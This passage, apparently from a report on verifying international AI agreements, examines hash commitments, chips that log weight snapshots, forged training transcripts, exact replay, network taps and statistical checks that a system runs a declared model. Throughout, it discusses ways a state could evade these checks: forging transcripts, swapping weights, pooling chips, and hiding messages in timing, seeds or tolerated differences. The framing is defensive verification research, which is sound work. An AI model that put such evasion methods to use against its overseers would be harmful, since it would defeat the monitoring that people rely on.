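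Perry and Zhukov write that an attacker would have to break both hash functions to break the combination. That is true of binding but not of hiding, because the combined value includes both hashes in full. If either function leaked information about its input, the rival could read that information. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that keep each security property as long as one of the functions has it.

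Using two hash functions adds almost no computation to ordinary hashing but a lot to a zero-knowledge proof. By Perry and Zhukov's figures, proving that one leaf belongs to a Merkle tree takes about 826,000 elementary equations with SHA-256 alone, compared with 4,050 with Poseidon, a function designed for such proofs. But cryptographers have had much less time to look for flaws in Poseidon.

If a hash function begins to look weak, the state can commit to the same entries again with a stronger one. It would have to show that the old and new commitments cover the same data, perhaps by opening both in a sealed audit environment. Commitments made before anyone found the flaw are usually safer than later ones, though nobody can be sure when a rival first found it in secret. A cheat who can find two files with the same hash still has to prepare both before committing, and changing an honest old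 commitment takes a much stronger attack.

Renewing the commitments can't restore secrecy, since the rival keeps the old ones. If the rival learned to reverse the hash, it might recover short fields, such as the amount of computation used in training, but it couldn't recover the weights, because a 32-byte hash can't contain a terabyte of data.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Researchers had years of warning that the older hash function SHA-1 would fail before anyone found two different files with the same hash. AI may shorten such warning periods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

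On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited recent discoveries but didn't specify which systems they affected. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

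Outside experts have tried to work out what the companies found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many signatures and connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. His main evidence is the agency's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency already favoured larger curves and RSA, an older method based on factoring, in its earlier guidance. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

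None of this suggests a weakness in hash functions. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in those standards after assessing research reported by Anthropic. One of the standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions, so a severe flaw in hash functions would probably have affected it. This is only indirect evidence, though, because SLH-DSA can tolerate collisions (two inputs with the same hash), and collisions would stop a commitment from being binding.

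Other parts of a committed inventory may be more exposed. Chained declarations need signatures, and many signatures in use today rely on elliptic curves, as do the most common verifiable random functions. The NSA's list, as Valsorda quotes it, also includes pairing-based cryptography, which the Warhead Passport uses for its proofs. If someone broke the curves behind those proofs, a state could forge a proof that a forbidden change obeyed the rules, although the hash commitments would still be binding. A new inventory could use post-quantum signatures from the start. The parties could also lodge each root with several independent bodies, so that its date wouldn't depend on a signature alone.

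Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. Secrecy makes sense as a defence against hackers, but in a treaty with China it could mean that only one party knows about a flaw. Pairing two hash functions would keep commitments binding if only one of them had the flaw. The Warhead Passport has no backup proof system.

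## Chips that log hashes of the weights they hold

To compare a committed inventory with what a state's computers do, the Verifier needs evidence from the computers themselves. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed getting it from the AI chips, which would log hashes of the random weight snapshots introduced earlier. An inspector who found a snapshot's hash in a chip's log could demand the data behind it and an account of the training that produced the snapshot.

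Shavit wanted to enforce rules on large training runs, so the proposal mostly covers models in training. The design is high-level and leaves several problems unsolved. Researchers have since built software that handles parts of the hardest problem, but nobody seems to have built a chip that logs hashes of its weights.

### Freezing a chip at random

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Each chip updates its shard after every training step, so the weights it holds are always current.

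In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would freeze the chip at random, with a tiny probability at every tick of its clock. It would then copy the shard to the owner's storage, hash the shard and keep the hash. The Verifier would get only the hash.

If snapshots came on a schedule, the owner could load harmless weights just before each one and restore the real weights afterwards. Overwriting an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 1.25 seconds at 64 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for the link between a chip and its host computer. Shavit also considered having a trusted server order the snapshots, but then the owner might swap the weights before the order reached the chip.

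The firmware could store the hash on the chip, in memory that no other software can write to, until an inspector reads it. This would suit a data centre with no outside connection. Or the chip could sign the hash, send it to a server that the Verifier trusts and stay frozen until the server confirms receipt. The Verifier would then have the log immediately, so the owner couldn't destroy it by destroying the chip.

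The firmware also has to find the weights. A chip's memory also holds training data and intermediate results, and every program arranges them differently. Shavit suggests that the firmware log the compiled program and the memory regions that supposedly hold the weights. Inspectors could later match that program to the owner's source code and work out where it put the weights. A stricter option is for a trusted server to examine and sign each program before the chip will run it, much as Apple approves software for iPhones. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed finding the weights among the main research challenges for on-chip verification, because an owner may write its code to hide where they are.

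The chips in a training run work in step, so when one pauses to take a snapshot, the others may have to wait. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, for a total of 1,000 snapshots a day. If each one stops the run for 1.25 seconds, the run loses about 21 minutes a day, or 1.4% of its time. The owner would also have to store up to 80 terabytes of snapshots every day. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as possible while still leaving a trace of every large run.

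### How many chips to inspect

The owner would report its chips' logs to the Verifier, but it could leave out the chips used in a forbidden run. To catch this, inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of who owns each one. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. An owner that didn't want foreign inspectors in its data centre could take out the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

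One incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so the inspectors need to find only one of the chips involved. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e<sup>−f T<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × T<sub>m</sub> / T

Here *H* is a number of operations, not a hash function.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
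| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | Operations above which a run counts as large | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> (an H100) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| T<sub>m</sub> | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
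| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The example is a projected model with 280 billion weights. Dividing *H* by *a* gives about 115,000 chip-days of work, so the run needs 314 chips for a year, or 0.314% of the owner's chips. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days (1 − e<sup>−3</sup>). A random inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. The chance of finding nothing in *n* inspections is (1 − 0.00298)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 10% when *n* is about 771. Inspectors would have to check that many chips a year, or about 63 in each 30-day period.

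Shavit repeats the calculation for other runs and other numbers of chips:

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
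| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch because they occupy fewer chips. The draft treaty discussed earlier would ban training at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For that limit, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year among 100,000 H100s.

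The formula also counts only snapshots taken after the run has passed *H* operations, because the owner has broken no rule before then. The 90% figure therefore applies to a run that continues to at least twice *H*. To catch a run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the Verifier must halve *H*, which raises the number of inspections from 771 to about 1,540. But Shavit also assumes that chips work at full speed throughout. Real training runs are much less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to find.

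An owner who spreads a run over fewer chips for longer is almost as likely to be caught. Each inspection is less likely to hit one of those chips, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspections, and Shavit shows that the two effects nearly cancel. If a run occupies 20% of the owner's chips and the Verifier has a 90% chance of catching it, using fewer chips for 100 times as long lowers that chance only to about 87%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

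Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the world would need. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the world's stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

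The estimate assumes 1,000 chips per inspector and leaves out the people and computers that would check training records, so the inspections may be less affordable than they look. The number of inspectors also rises in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would require 1,160 inspectors. Faster chips would require more inspectors too, because a training run of a given size could then use fewer chips.

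### From a hash to a training run

An inspector can learn almost nothing from a logged hash alone. To explain the hash, the owner needs a training transcript, which records the run's settings, its training data in order, and the checkpoints saved. The owner would give the Verifier hashes of the transcript and keep the transcript itself. The owner would need transcripts for small runs too, because a shard of weights from a small run looks just like one from a large run.

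Repeating every training run in full would cost as much as the original training, so the Verifier would repeat only parts. Shavit takes this idea from proof of learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model. In Shavit's version, the checks take place in a sealed audit environment that both sides trust:

1. The owner loads the snapshot and the relevant parts of the transcript. The computers hash them and compare the results with the chip's log and the hashes that the owner handed over earlier.
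2. The computers take a checkpoint, W<sub>i</sub>, and train it on the recorded data for *k* steps. The result is W′<sub>i+k</sub>.
3. They compare it with the checkpoint in the transcript, W<sub>i+k</sub>, and accept the segment if ‖W<sub>i+k</sub> − W′<sub>i+k</sub>‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. If a model had three weights, the distance between (0.50, −0.20, 0.10) and (0.51, −0.20, 0.08) would be √(0.01² + 0² + 0.02²), or about 0.022. The tolerance ε allows for errors that make repeated runs differ slightly.

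The Verifier chooses which segments to repeat, and must include one that leads to the snapshot. The computers then measure the distance between the shard from the chip and the same slice of the repeated model, because the two may differ slightly, in which case their hashes wouldn't match. The hash shows that the owner has produced the exact data the chip held, and the distance test shows that the declared training leads to approximately the same data.

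Once the Verifier accepts the transcript, it can use the same sealed computers to check compliance with the rules. The rules might limit total computation, forbid certain training data or set a maximum score on a test. The Verifier could also check that the commitments to the checkpoints appear in the state's declared inventory.

### Forged transcripts

A state that has trained a forbidden model might invent a harmless training history for it. Most simply, it could claim that a snapshot of the trained weights shows the random numbers with which training began. It could also report one long run as many short ones, claiming that each started from random numbers when it actually started from the final weights of the previous run. Shavit would prevent both lies by requiring every run to start from numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed. The Verifier could then generate the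 same numbers and compare them with the reported starting weights.

A subtler forgery would fake only a small part of the transcript. Suppose a state honestly carries out 999 of a transcript's 1,000 segments and fakes only the one in which a harmless model turns into the forbidden one. A Verifier who repeats ten segments at random has a 1% chance of picking the fake. Shavit suggests requiring the state to disclose the distance between successive checkpoints, which would help the Verifier because a sudden jump would stand out. The state could make the jump less visible by spreading it over many segments, but random checks would then be more likely to hit one of them.

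The tolerance also helps forgers, who only have to find training data that leads to within ε of the next checkpoint. Researchers soon published attacks on proof of learning in which forged transcripts passed the original checks. Shavit describes the whole literature up to 2023 as heuristic, meaning that it offered plausible tests but didn't prove how hard cheating was.

A treaty needs a stronger method than proof of learning, which was meant to stop someone who has only the finished model and the unordered training data from posing as the model's developer. A state under inspection knows the true transcript, which makes a false one easier to write, and might be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit calls this stronger method "Proof-of-Training-Transcript". It would have to accept honest transcripts nearly always, take at most some time *J* to run, and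 ensure that a convincing forgery takes at least some time *F*. The larger *F* is compared with the time training takes, the better. Shavit left finding a provably secure and efficient method as an open problem.

In the meantime, the early commitment to settings and training data described above would make forgery harder. A chip could log the commitment to prove that it came before the snapshots. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret until the state has handed over the transcript's hashes. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

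Committing to the data in advance doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, so this limitation matters more than it did in 2023.

### Where training noise comes from

Repeating a training run usually doesn't give exactly the same weights, so the Verifier can't rely on setting ε to zero and comparing hashes. The weights differ because computers round numbers, and the rounded result depends on the order in which they add them. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice gives 256. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. A chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips and programs combine the parts in different orders. The tiny differences grow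 over thousands of training steps.

This noise is less random than it looks. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. The results matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and number of requests handled together stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, in which parallel units add to the same number in an order that varies from run to run.

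Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a small model's calculations on several types of Nvidia chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) does the same for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training and inference, as long as the Verifier knows which chip the owner used. With tools like these, an owner can't blame a mismatch on rounding, and the Verifier may not need a chip of the same type. But Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds other calculations and much more communication between chips, which the Verifier would have to reproduce in the right order.

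*TAO* (2025) instead keeps the tolerance but sets a separate limit for each operation in a model, based on both mathematical bounds on rounding errors and errors measured in practice. If two parties disagree about a result, the method narrows the dispute down to a single operation. Developers can keep using their fast, ordinary software, but a determined cheat can still make changes that stay within the limits.

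### Training that anyone can replay exactly

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a language model whose training anyone can repeat bit for bit, even on a different kind of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training data and the source of every random number. They trained the 1.6-billion-weight model on 48 H100s for about 28 days. After each of the 80,957 steps, the software hashed the weights, the data and the other information needed to continue training. The team published a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with a tool that replays steps on Nvidia chips, Apple computers or ordinary processors.

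The team got an early test of the method when engineering problems forced it to restart the run from earlier checkpoints. Each restart repeated some steps, so the team could compare the new hashes with the originals.

An auditor can therefore check a segment by replaying it and comparing hashes, which leaves no tolerance for forgers to exploit. Replaying eight 100-step segments, about 1% of the run, would take one H100 about nine days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine. The original run took more than 1,300 chip-days.

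The main drawback is that training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software on the same 48 chips. A state would be unlikely to accept such a slowdown for its largest training runs. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, which otherwise took roughly 22 seconds, but the team expects to eliminate nearly all of the added time by hashing on the AI chips themselves. The model is also small. By a common rule of thumb, its training took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, some 2,500 times fewer than the run in the worked example.

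Exact repetition may slow computation much less when the Verifier can use the same type of chip. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its large model DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end, so the same calculation on the same hardware always gives the same bits. DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication with its own. Cankaya notes that the company reports very little loss of speed. DeepSeek didn't do this for a treaty, but its work suggests that a frontier developer could make its transcripts repeatable with an acceptable loss of speed. A sealed audit environment would then need the same chips and software, including the same driver version, since a driver update can change the results.

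*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the work of checking in another way. Its system multiplies each table of weights by a smaller fixed table and hashes the result, which is faster than hashing all the weights at every step. It adds this hash to a signed chain of records, along with hashes of the training data. While training continues, the trainer's own machines replay a random 1% of the steps, so a verifier only has to check the records. On a model with 2 billion weights split across two chips, the system lengthened training by at most 19%.

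Liu and Sharma then tried to cheat the system by adding, removing and replacing training data. It caught them almost every time they changed enough to poison a model by the standards of earlier research. They also tried to change a smaller model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but couldn't do so meaningfully without damaging the model. However, they had spread their data changes evenly over the run. If a trainer falsified only one step, there would be about a 1% chance of that step being replayed, which is the same weakness as in the transcript with one fake segment.

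A bigger difficulty for a treaty is that the trainer runs the software that signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, and they protect it by scrambling its code. This may be enough for a public leaderboard, one of the uses they propose, but an intelligence agency with months to study the program would probably get past the scrambling. Signing the records in the chip's firmware would be safer if the Verifier could trust the firmware.

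*Verde* (2025) lets customers check training they have paid outside companies to do. Its approach, refereed delegation, gives the same job to several companies and settles any disagreement between them. This is less useful between rival states, because a state won't give its secret training data to a second company just to compare results.

Shavit's open problem therefore has a partial solution. For ordinary training on data chosen in advance, developers can now make transcripts that someone else can check exactly. No published method yet guarantees that a state couldn't forge one at an affordable cost, especially when the Verifier can check only a small sample and the model generates its own data. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the detection of code and data designed to fool such checks as an open challenge, and the 2026 systems don't remove it. (Cryptographic proofs of training could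 avoid replaying segments altogether, but they have been far too slow for large models.)

### What the logs would miss

One limit Shavit concedes is that AI chips have many other uses, such as climate modelling. The firmware has no simple way to tell these uses from training, and the logging might be too much trouble for students and small research groups. Some chips would therefore be exempt until someone finds a reliable test, and the Verifier could draw conclusions only about the chips that the owner let it monitor. Shavit suggests pressing owners to allow monitoring of more chips over time.

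Older chips are another gap. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might not be able to upgrade them or even find them. Because of these chips and consumer chips, the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. The older AI chips matter less as newer ones surpass them, but a state could still save them for a secret project.

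Owners can also pool their chips. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 H100s, split the run from the worked example, so that each contributes about 31 chips. If inspectors check 771 chips a year at only one of the companies, their chance of catching the run drops from 90% to about 21%. To get back to 90%, they would have to inspect all ten companies at the same rate, for a total of 7,710 chips a year. In an agreement between states, a government could order its companies to split a run this way. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, which is practical only for the largest runs.

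The design doesn't cover small training runs, even though small models can do serious harm. It also couldn't stop the use of a forbidden model after training, because the owner could run copies on consumer chips.

### What exists today

No chip on the market appears to log snapshots of its weights for an outside inspector, and there seems to be no published prototype of firmware that would do this. Some of the parts exist. Many AI chips can already check that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and can produce attestations. Nvidia has also used firmware to limit customers' cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

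In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that the vast majority of the verification methods it covered would need years of research and development before they could be used. It also discussed adding a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. The report estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) mentions another proposal, small components attached to a chip's memory that would monitor the data going in and out.

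The two training systems from September 2026 come closest to a working version. They show that hashing weights during training is practical, but because they run as software on computers that the trainer controls, they don't show that a chip could do it against its owner's wishes. Cankaya's design with taps on network cables avoids much of this difficulty by collecting evidence outside the chip.

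### Snapshots of a model in use

Shavit notes in a footnote that inspectors could check models in use in a similar way, by taking snapshots of their weights and verifying them later. This may be the most valuable use of the idea for a declared inventory. It is also technically easier than checking training, because a model's weights don't normally change while it answers requests. The weights in the snapshot should match the declared ones exactly, so the Verifier needs no transcript or distance test to find out whether the model is on the list.

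The parties would still have to agree on how to divide the weights. An operator might spread a model over eight chips one day and sixteen the next, which produces different shards with different hashes. If the inventory commits to the weights in small numbered pieces, as in the one-megabyte example earlier, the sealed audit environment can divide each snapshot into the same pieces and check each one.

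Snapshots would also have to be far more frequent. Suppose a state runs a forbidden model on 1,000 chips for an hour. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the firmware records about four snapshots of the model. If the chips send their hashes straight to the Verifier, those four are enough to alert it. But if the hashes stay on the chips and the state leaves them out of its report, inspectors who check 63 of its 100,000 chips that month have only about a 0.3% chance of finding any of the four hashes.

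## Checking that a running system uses a declared model

No chip on the market logs weight snapshots for inspectors, so a Verifier that wanted to check running systems soon would need other evidence. Cankaya proposes collecting it from network cables. In his design, taps hash all the traffic entering or leaving a group of AI chips, and the Verifier receives only the signed hashes. The Verifier later picks some at random, and the Prover must produce the traffic behind them and show that a declared model gives the same answers to the same requests.

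The design works with the AI chips data centres already have. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants states to be able to install it within months.

### One request, from arrival to audit

Suppose a hospital sends a medical report to a model in State A and asks for a summary. The report has 5,400 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and the summary has 600.

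1. The request arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it and passes it through a tap to a group of a few hundred chips, which write the summary. The summary leaves through the same tap one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting the contents. One hash might cover the end of the hospital's request and the start of another customer's.
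3. The tap sends the signed hashes out over an optical fibre. A glass splitter copies the light to both parties, and each records when the hashes arrive. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because someone could hide a message in their last digits.
4. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest stating which hashes cover the hospital's request, which model answered it and with what settings.
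5. Months later, the Verifier happens to choose those hashes. It sends the challenge into a sealed audit environment over a one-way link.
6. The Prover loads the recorded traffic, the manifest entry and the declared weights. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each have a computer inside that they trust. Each computer reassembles the request and the summary, then checks the traffic against the hashes and the model against the inventory.
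7. Each computer hands the request to a faster machine, which runs the model again. The faster machine never receives the recorded summary, so it can't simply copy it. The trusted computer compares the two summaries.
8. If all three computers agree, the result leaves over a link that both parties can watch. When nothing is wrong, the result may consist only of the hashes that the Verifier chose.

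Engineers have built simpler versions of the sealed audit environment to inspect nuclear weapons. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyses a warhead's radiation with jointly developed software and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

Network taps are also common. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to record and timestamp its traffic. A treaty tap would also have to block hidden messages, which a state could encode in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that rewrites those parts and evens out the timing. Some header values have to be unpredictable for security, so the Prover and the Verifier would jointly generate them using a digital coin flip. The device exists only as a specification, but the paper estimates that a demonstration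 version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What a match establishes

A match shows that the declared weights produce the recorded answer from the recorded request. This is stronger evidence that the system used those weights when few other models would give the same answer. Thousands of models might reply "yes" to a question, but very few would write the same 600-token summary word for word.

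The Prover can strengthen the evidence by also recording a hash of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. Cankaya suggests hashing the activations in the last layer at the last token. Those numbers depend on nearly everything the model calculated before them, so a different model would almost certainly give a different hash.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a loophole in checking activations alone. A cheating Prover could have a forbidden model write the summary, then run the declared model over the finished text and record the activations from that run. Those activations would match on replay. The Verifier therefore also has to check that the declared model would have chosen each token. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the audit needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates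 its random choices. The Prover shouldn't be free to pick the seed, because it could try many seeds until one gave an answer that carried a hidden message. A coin flip between the parties could presumably supply seeds as well.

A match also can't show that the chips did nothing else. While one model was summarising the hospital's report, a forbidden model could have been running on the same chips without sending anything out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outer cables don't directly prevent secret work. The taps make it hard to get the results out, which would stop a secret chatbot but might not stop a training run whose owner is willing to wait.

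### Why the same request can give a different answer

Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, as the training experiments showed. When a model is in use, that order also depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several requests together in a batch to save time, and the software chooses different programs, called kernels, for different batch sizes. The hospital's summary can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the server.

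Most of these differences are too small to affect the answer. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the top-scoring token.

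*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the errors in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted the numbers by up to about 0.0000001 in a 32-bit format and 0.0001 in a 16-bit format. In one 8-bit format the shift reached 0.03, because the software rescales all the texts in a batch together. To replay a request in that format, an auditor would also need the other customers' texts. In Cankaya's experiments with language models, the results depended on the number of other requests but never on their content.

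### Exact replay

Cankaya proposes dealing with rounding by recording its causes. The auditor needs to know the exact weights and the conditions that Cankaya kept fixed in the experiments described earlier, such as the chip type and software versions. Normally only the batch size changes while a model is running, and logging it takes one whole number per step. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, Cankaya found that batch size did not change the results of the calculations for reading the prompt, although it could still change those for writing the answer.

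Changing software versions can substantially alter a model's internal values. They changed by 1–5% when Cankaya moved from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1, but didn't change on the chip he tested when he moved from 12.8 to 12.9.

Cankaya's emulator, which runs on ordinary processors, made no errors in 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small model. By his figures, the arithmetic for checking 3,200 average requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would occupy about three server processors. He expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten, but 30 processors would still be a trivial expense for a state. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. Cankaya got identical results when he ran several such models repeatedly on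 real chips.

Rounding errors can help the Verifier. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the rounding may change and the recorded answers may no longer match on replay. DeepSeek's software gives the same result at any batch size, which makes replay easier but removes this clue. A treaty might therefore require software whose rounding depends on the batch size.

A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay requires every library, custom kernel, compiler and network program to behave predictably, and that an update to any of them can break the replay without warning. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep testing it forever. The reader predicted that this would slow honest and forbidden work alike and drive both onto unmonitored chips.

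Cankaya replied that popular inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. That seems about right, although the audit environment for inference would still need upkeep. Operators update their software often, and the environment would need a working copy of every version that produced a record the Verifier might still challenge.

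### Statistical tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues accept that the replay may differ slightly and measure whether the differences are larger than rounding can explain. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way most software chooses tokens. The model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓ<sub>i</sub>. The software adds a random number *g<sub>i</sub>*, which it generates from the seed and multiplies by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor repeats this with the same seed and calculates

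gap = (ℓ<sub>replay</sub> + T × g<sub>replay</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>recorded</sub> + T × g<sub>recorded</sub>),

where "replay" is the token that wins in the auditor's run and "recorded" is the token in the Prover's record. Suppose "fever" wins the replay with 7.31, just ahead of "temperature" with 7.30. If the record has "temperature", the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily have swapped the two. If the record has "fracture", which scored 4.20, the gap is 3.11, which is very hard to blame on rounding. The auditor averages the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

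Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. With an honest operator, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. They also tried to detect an operator that had compressed the model's weights from 16 bits each to 4. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the operator compressed only the model's working memory. A completely different model should be easier to detect than either, since it would choose different tokens much more often.

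The method worked less well when honest setups varied. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of chip, they could no longer use the averaged gaps to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model. Matching the auditor's chips and software to the operator's solved the problem.

Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It needs less data than TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025), which records the largest activations in the last layer. Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues, 2025) needs no access to the system's internals. It collects many answers from the system and tests whether a trusted copy of the model would produce the same mix of answers.

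| Method | What the auditor compares | What the operator must record or share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Every bit of the result | Hardware, software and batch sizes | One wrong detail can cause a mismatch |
| Token-DiFR | Each token with the replay's choice | Random seed | Needs hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | Up to about 7 bytes per token in the hardest test | Can't show that the model chose the tokens |
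| TOPLOC | The 128 largest activations | 32 bytes per token for similar accuracy in that test | Can't show that the model chose the tokens, and its standard threshold misses compressed copies |
| Model Equality Testing | The overall mix of answers | Nothing | A different system might produce a similar mix |

Statistical checks suit a customer who wants to know whether a cloud company is secretly serving a lower-quality model. Karvonen and colleagues tried one simple attack, in which the operator adjusts the temperature to disguise a compressed model, and Token-DiFR still detected it. A state would try much harder to evade detection. It could also use the tolerated differences to smuggle out information gradually in answers that pass the check. Exact replay tolerates no differences, so it seems the better choice between rival states wherever the operator's software allows it.

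### How many requests to check

If a fraction *p* of the recorded workloads used an undeclared model and the Verifier challenges *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

When 0.1% of workloads break the rules, 3,000 challenges give 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 95%.

| Challenges | 1% undeclared | 0.1% undeclared | 0.01% undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
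| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 63% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of workloads. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. The Verifier would have to check only one request in about 5.7 million to have a 95% chance of detecting cheating on 0.1% of requests.

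But 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million requests a day, and a state could do a lot of harm with far fewer. If weapons designers sent a forbidden model 1,000 requests a day, 3,000 daily challenges would have about a 0.02% chance of catching at least one of those requests on a given day and about a 6% chance over a year. A 95% chance within a single day would take about 51 million challenges. Random checks therefore work well for detecting mass use of an undeclared model but would probably miss a small team using one secretly.

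The formula also assumes that a check always exposes an undeclared model. If a check did so only half the time, the 95% would fall to 78%. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the taps recorded every workload.

### Telling a fault from a violation

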